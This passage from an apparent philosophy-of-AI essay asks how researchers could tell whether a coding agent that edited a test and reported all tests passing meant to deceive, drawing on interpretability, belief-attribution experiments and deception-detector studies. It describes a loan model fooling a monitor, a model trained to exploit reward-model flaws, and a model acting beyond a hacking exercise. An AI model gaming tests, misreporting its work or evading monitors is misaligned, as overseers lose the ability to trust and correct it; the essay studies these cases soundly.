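*logit P(act) = α + β (logit z − logit τ)*, where *logit x = ln(x / (1 − x))*

Here *τ* is the degree of belief at which a rational agent would start to act. If missing a case of kidney disease is twice as bad as ordering a needless test, *τ* is one third, and if the two are equally bad, it is one half. A model with *z* = 0.4 should therefore order the test in the first situation but not in the second.

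For the most capable models, Smolin and Wilder used the belief inferred from some of the answers to rank the others correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. The predictions also held for kinds of question and subject areas they had left out when fitting the formula. Results were much worse for weaker models. They also split a model's run into several copies partway through its reasoning and found that its beliefs changed as it reasoned, so it is sometimes better to attribute a belief to one run than to the model as a whole.

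Sixteen separate habits could produce some of this pattern if they all depended on the same fact, such as a patient's age. Separate habits are a weaker explanation of why decisions shift correctly when the payoffs change, as they should on Davidson's account if a belief is combining with a desire. But the experimenters supplied the payoffs, whereas researchers trying to identify an intention would also have to infer the agent's goal. A different goal combined with a different belief can often explain the same behaviour.

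The method also needs observations from many situations, while an investigator usually starts with one edit. Running the coding agent in other situations would help, but the agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Even an interpretationist would then find internal evidence useful for predicting what the agent would do in situations where nobody has observed it. If such a prediction turned out wrong, the interpretationist would judge the intention by the behaviour.

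Millière and Buckner recall a thought experiment that makes it hard to accept that behaviour alone settles whether a system has intentions. Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a huge table of possible exchanges. The hypothesis that it has intentions would fit its behaviour as well as it fits any person's. Real language models aren't Blockheads, since they have limited capacity to memorise and write text that appears nowhere in their training data. Still, an interpretationist has to say either that Blockhead has intentions or that it matters how a system produces its behaviour. I find the second answer more plausible than most investigators would find the first, and it makes internal evidence relevant again.

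### An act that is already under way

Michael Thompson denies that an intention is an inner state. He starts from ordinary explanations such as "I'm breaking eggs because I'm making an omelette", which explains one action by a larger action it belongs to, without mentioning a desire or any other mental state. "I intend to make an omelette" explains an action in the same way, but at an earlier stage, when less of the omelette exists. On this view, whether the coding agent was cheating depends on what larger action the edit was part of. The agent might have been bringing the tests up to date or passing off broken code.

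We would normally judge what an agent intended by an edit from the steps before and after it. But suppose two agents with different weights have made the same edit to a test, and the programmer stops both at that moment. One would have gone on to explain that the test was out of date, and the other would have hidden the change. If they were already doing different things, the difference can't be in their later steps, because those never happened. It must depend on something true of the agents when they were stopped, which for a network means its weights, activations or text.

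Thompson could accept that an internal state could be evidence of what an agent was doing without being its intention. A walk depends on muscles and nerves, and a doctor can learn from them whether someone was about to take another step, but none of them is the walk. Followers of Anscombe should therefore reject the claim that "this feature is the intention to deceive", but they can accept the feature as evidence that deception was under way. They also have less reason to expect a single state to play every role of an intention, so a failure to find one would trouble them less than it would trouble Bratman.

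### Whether a language model can mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models lack the intentions that meaning requires. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge her statement false, so "bat" must have meant the animal, because she intended it to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, since sounds and marks have no meaning by themselves. If they are right that models lack such intentions, the coding agent's report that all tests pass means nothing and can't be a lie.

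On this account, an intention need not be conscious or explicit. An implicit intention is a connection between a speaker's internal representation and what the speaker does. Sita, for example, has one because her thought about an animal explains her choice of words. Since the account defines an implicit intention by the role a representation plays in behavior, researchers can test for one in a network.

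Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to expect a negative result. One is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat is meant. The vector is the same where the word enters the network, but attention then adjusts it to fit the surrounding words. Researchers could have a model write Sita's sentence after a passage about caves and again after one about cricket, swap the activations at "bat", and see whether the next sentence mentions wings or a handle. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that training teaches models only to predict tokens. Millière and Buckner call this kind of argument the redescription fallacy, because it leaves out later training and treats the goal that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does.

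A further reason for doubt, which is harder to answer, is that the same kind of network can process text, proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors seems to settle that they concern bats and not just the word "bat". Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply that people often refer to things they know almost nothing about. Someone who knows of Peano only from a website that wrongly says he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic is still referring to Peano when they repeat the claim, because they picked up the name from people who use it for him. A model could pick it up in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that to borrow a name, one must intend to use it as others do. They use Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, and so is not referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think that the required intention could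 be very slight, and they see no clear argument that models can't have it.

Borrowing doesn't explain how a model could introduce a name of its own. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) reports that models appear to do this, for example by naming parts of pictures they have made out of text characters. This is a puzzle because naming something new seems to require an intention to refer to it. Lederman and Mahowald propose an interpretationist solution, on which models have such intentions if attributing them best explains what the models do.

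The dispute affects some charges against the coding agent more than others. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if models have any implicit intentions, these are intentions to predict tokens. An intention to write 4.34 on a certain line is close to that. Their argument counts much more strongly against an intention to mislead the programmer, because that intention concerns what a person will believe.

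### Several explanations of one network

A technical objection applies even if intentions are internal states and models can have them. Researchers may find more than one internal explanation that passes their tests. Consider a network that should output 1 when exactly one of two inputs, *A* and *B*, is 1. It could compute either of these:

*(A or B) and not (A and B)*

*(A and not B) or (B and not A)*

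Two algorithms can give the same outputs, so researchers look inside the network to find out which one it uses. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues did this exhaustively for small networks that compute simple logical functions. They found that several different circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, that a single circuit could have several interpretations, and that more than one algorithm could pass tests based on interventions.

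Denis Sutter and colleagues showed in the same year that, under fairly mild assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they place no limit on how they translate between the two. To see why, suppose the algorithm has an intermediate value *v*. The researchers need a translation *T* that splits the network's activations *h* into *v* and a remainder *r*:

*T(h) = (v, r)*

They test it by changing *v* to *v′*, translating back into activations, and checking that the network gives the output the algorithm would give. But the network already has activations that lead to each possible output, and a flexible enough translation can send *(v′, r)* to activations that lead to the right one. The match is then due to the translation and tells us nothing about how the network normally computes. Sutter and colleagues obtained perfect matches even for language models with random weights,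 which couldn't do the task.

The same problem arises for evidence from behaviour. Smolin and Wilder note that a single number could encode any behaviour if the rule for reading it were complicated enough, so they required that a higher degree of belief never make the corresponding act less likely. They also tried a more flexible rule and a second hidden number, but neither detectably improved the predictions.

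Researchers usually consider only simple translations of internal states, such as the single directions that linear probes read. This prevents the trick, but it assumes that networks store what matters in a simple form. A better safeguard is to choose the translation using one set of runs, keep it fixed, and use it to predict the effects of interventions in new situations, such as the one with the read-only test file. Researchers should also apply the whole procedure to a network with random weights, because a procedure that detects an intention to deceive there would detect one in any network.

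Williams and colleagues think some of this variety is harmless. A sparse autoencoder may produce one feature for a topic or several narrower ones, depending on the settings researchers choose, and many researchers worry about which set is correct. Williams and colleagues answer that biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells and molecules without having to choose one true description, and that different ways of dividing up a network may likewise suit different purposes.

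This answer works when the explanations are compatible. A feature for changing a price and several features for the digits involved may describe the same edit in more or less detail. But cheating and misreading are incompatible explanations, because they imply different beliefs and predict different behaviour when the programmer explains the rule. If two explanations fit every experiment so far and only one involves deceit, researchers need another experiment to distinguish them before they can conclude that there was deceit.

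### Cases where the answer is known

The usual way to check a test is to try it on cases with known answers. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't have enough such cases for deceptive intent. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring something about. They see three obstacles to finding clear examples.

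A deceptive act may be only a reflex. For example, a dog whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, but plays once it is outside. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the second explanation is more plausible. The same question arises for a model trained to assess loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. The model learned to summarise the other applicants in more critical language. This fooled the monitor, but the model may have learned only a habit of describing some people harshly, without planning to conceal anything.

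Researchers have often found it difficult to make ordinary chatbots deceive anyone, so they put them in fictional situations that encourage deception. It is then unclear whether the model wants anyone to believe something false or is following an instruction to play a deceptive character. A prompt may also change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts what it says elsewhere may be sincere rather than a lie.

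Researchers can try to avoid these problems by training a model to have a known objective. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 by teaching a model about flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and training it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited flaws that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. This suggests a general aim, because separate habits wouldn't extend to the new flaws. Four teams who didn't know the objective examined the model, and three discovered it using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data.

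Researchers can measure how often a method misses an objective by testing it on models that trainers gave that objective. They can measure false alarms by also testing it on similar models without the objective. These rates may not hold for an objective that nobody intended, because one that trainers add in a separate stage may be easier to find than one that developed gradually.

Such models also can't settle whether the objective is an intention, because knowing what they rewarded doesn't tell the trainers what the model is trying to do when it acts. Smith and colleagues mention a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. Researchers could label every wrong answer as deceptive, and a detector might learn to identify them perfectly, but the model is probably just responding to a name. Smith and colleagues conclude that working out the beliefs and motives of a specially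 trained model raises much the same problems as for any other model.

They think labels based on a model's written reasoning are sound for 2025 models, but they expect such labels to become less reliable. The later hacking exercises already give reason for caution, because Claude Mythos 5 often kept acting outside the exercise even after acknowledging that its target might be real.

Early thermometer makers had a similar problem because they had no independent measure of temperature. They began with fixed points, such as melting ice, where they had good reason to expect the same temperature each time. Researchers can create fixed points for simple intentions. If they force the coding agent to type 4.34 when it was about to type something else, they know that it didn't mean to, so a criterion fails if it implies that the agent intended to type 4.34. In the opposite case, the programmer explains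 that the rounding rule has changed and asks the agent to write 4.34 in the test. If the agent has intentions at all, it intends to make that change when it carries out the request.

A fixed point for deceit is harder to create, because an agent that deceives on request may only be role-playing. Researchers would have to check a criterion on ordinary edits and then rely on it in cases unlike any they had checked. They could reduce the risk by testing the same run against several criteria that use different measurements. If the edit stops when researchers remove the agent's expectation that the programmer will be fooled, and the agent also starts looking for a new way to hide the bug when the old one fails, a fault in one method is less likely to explain both results.
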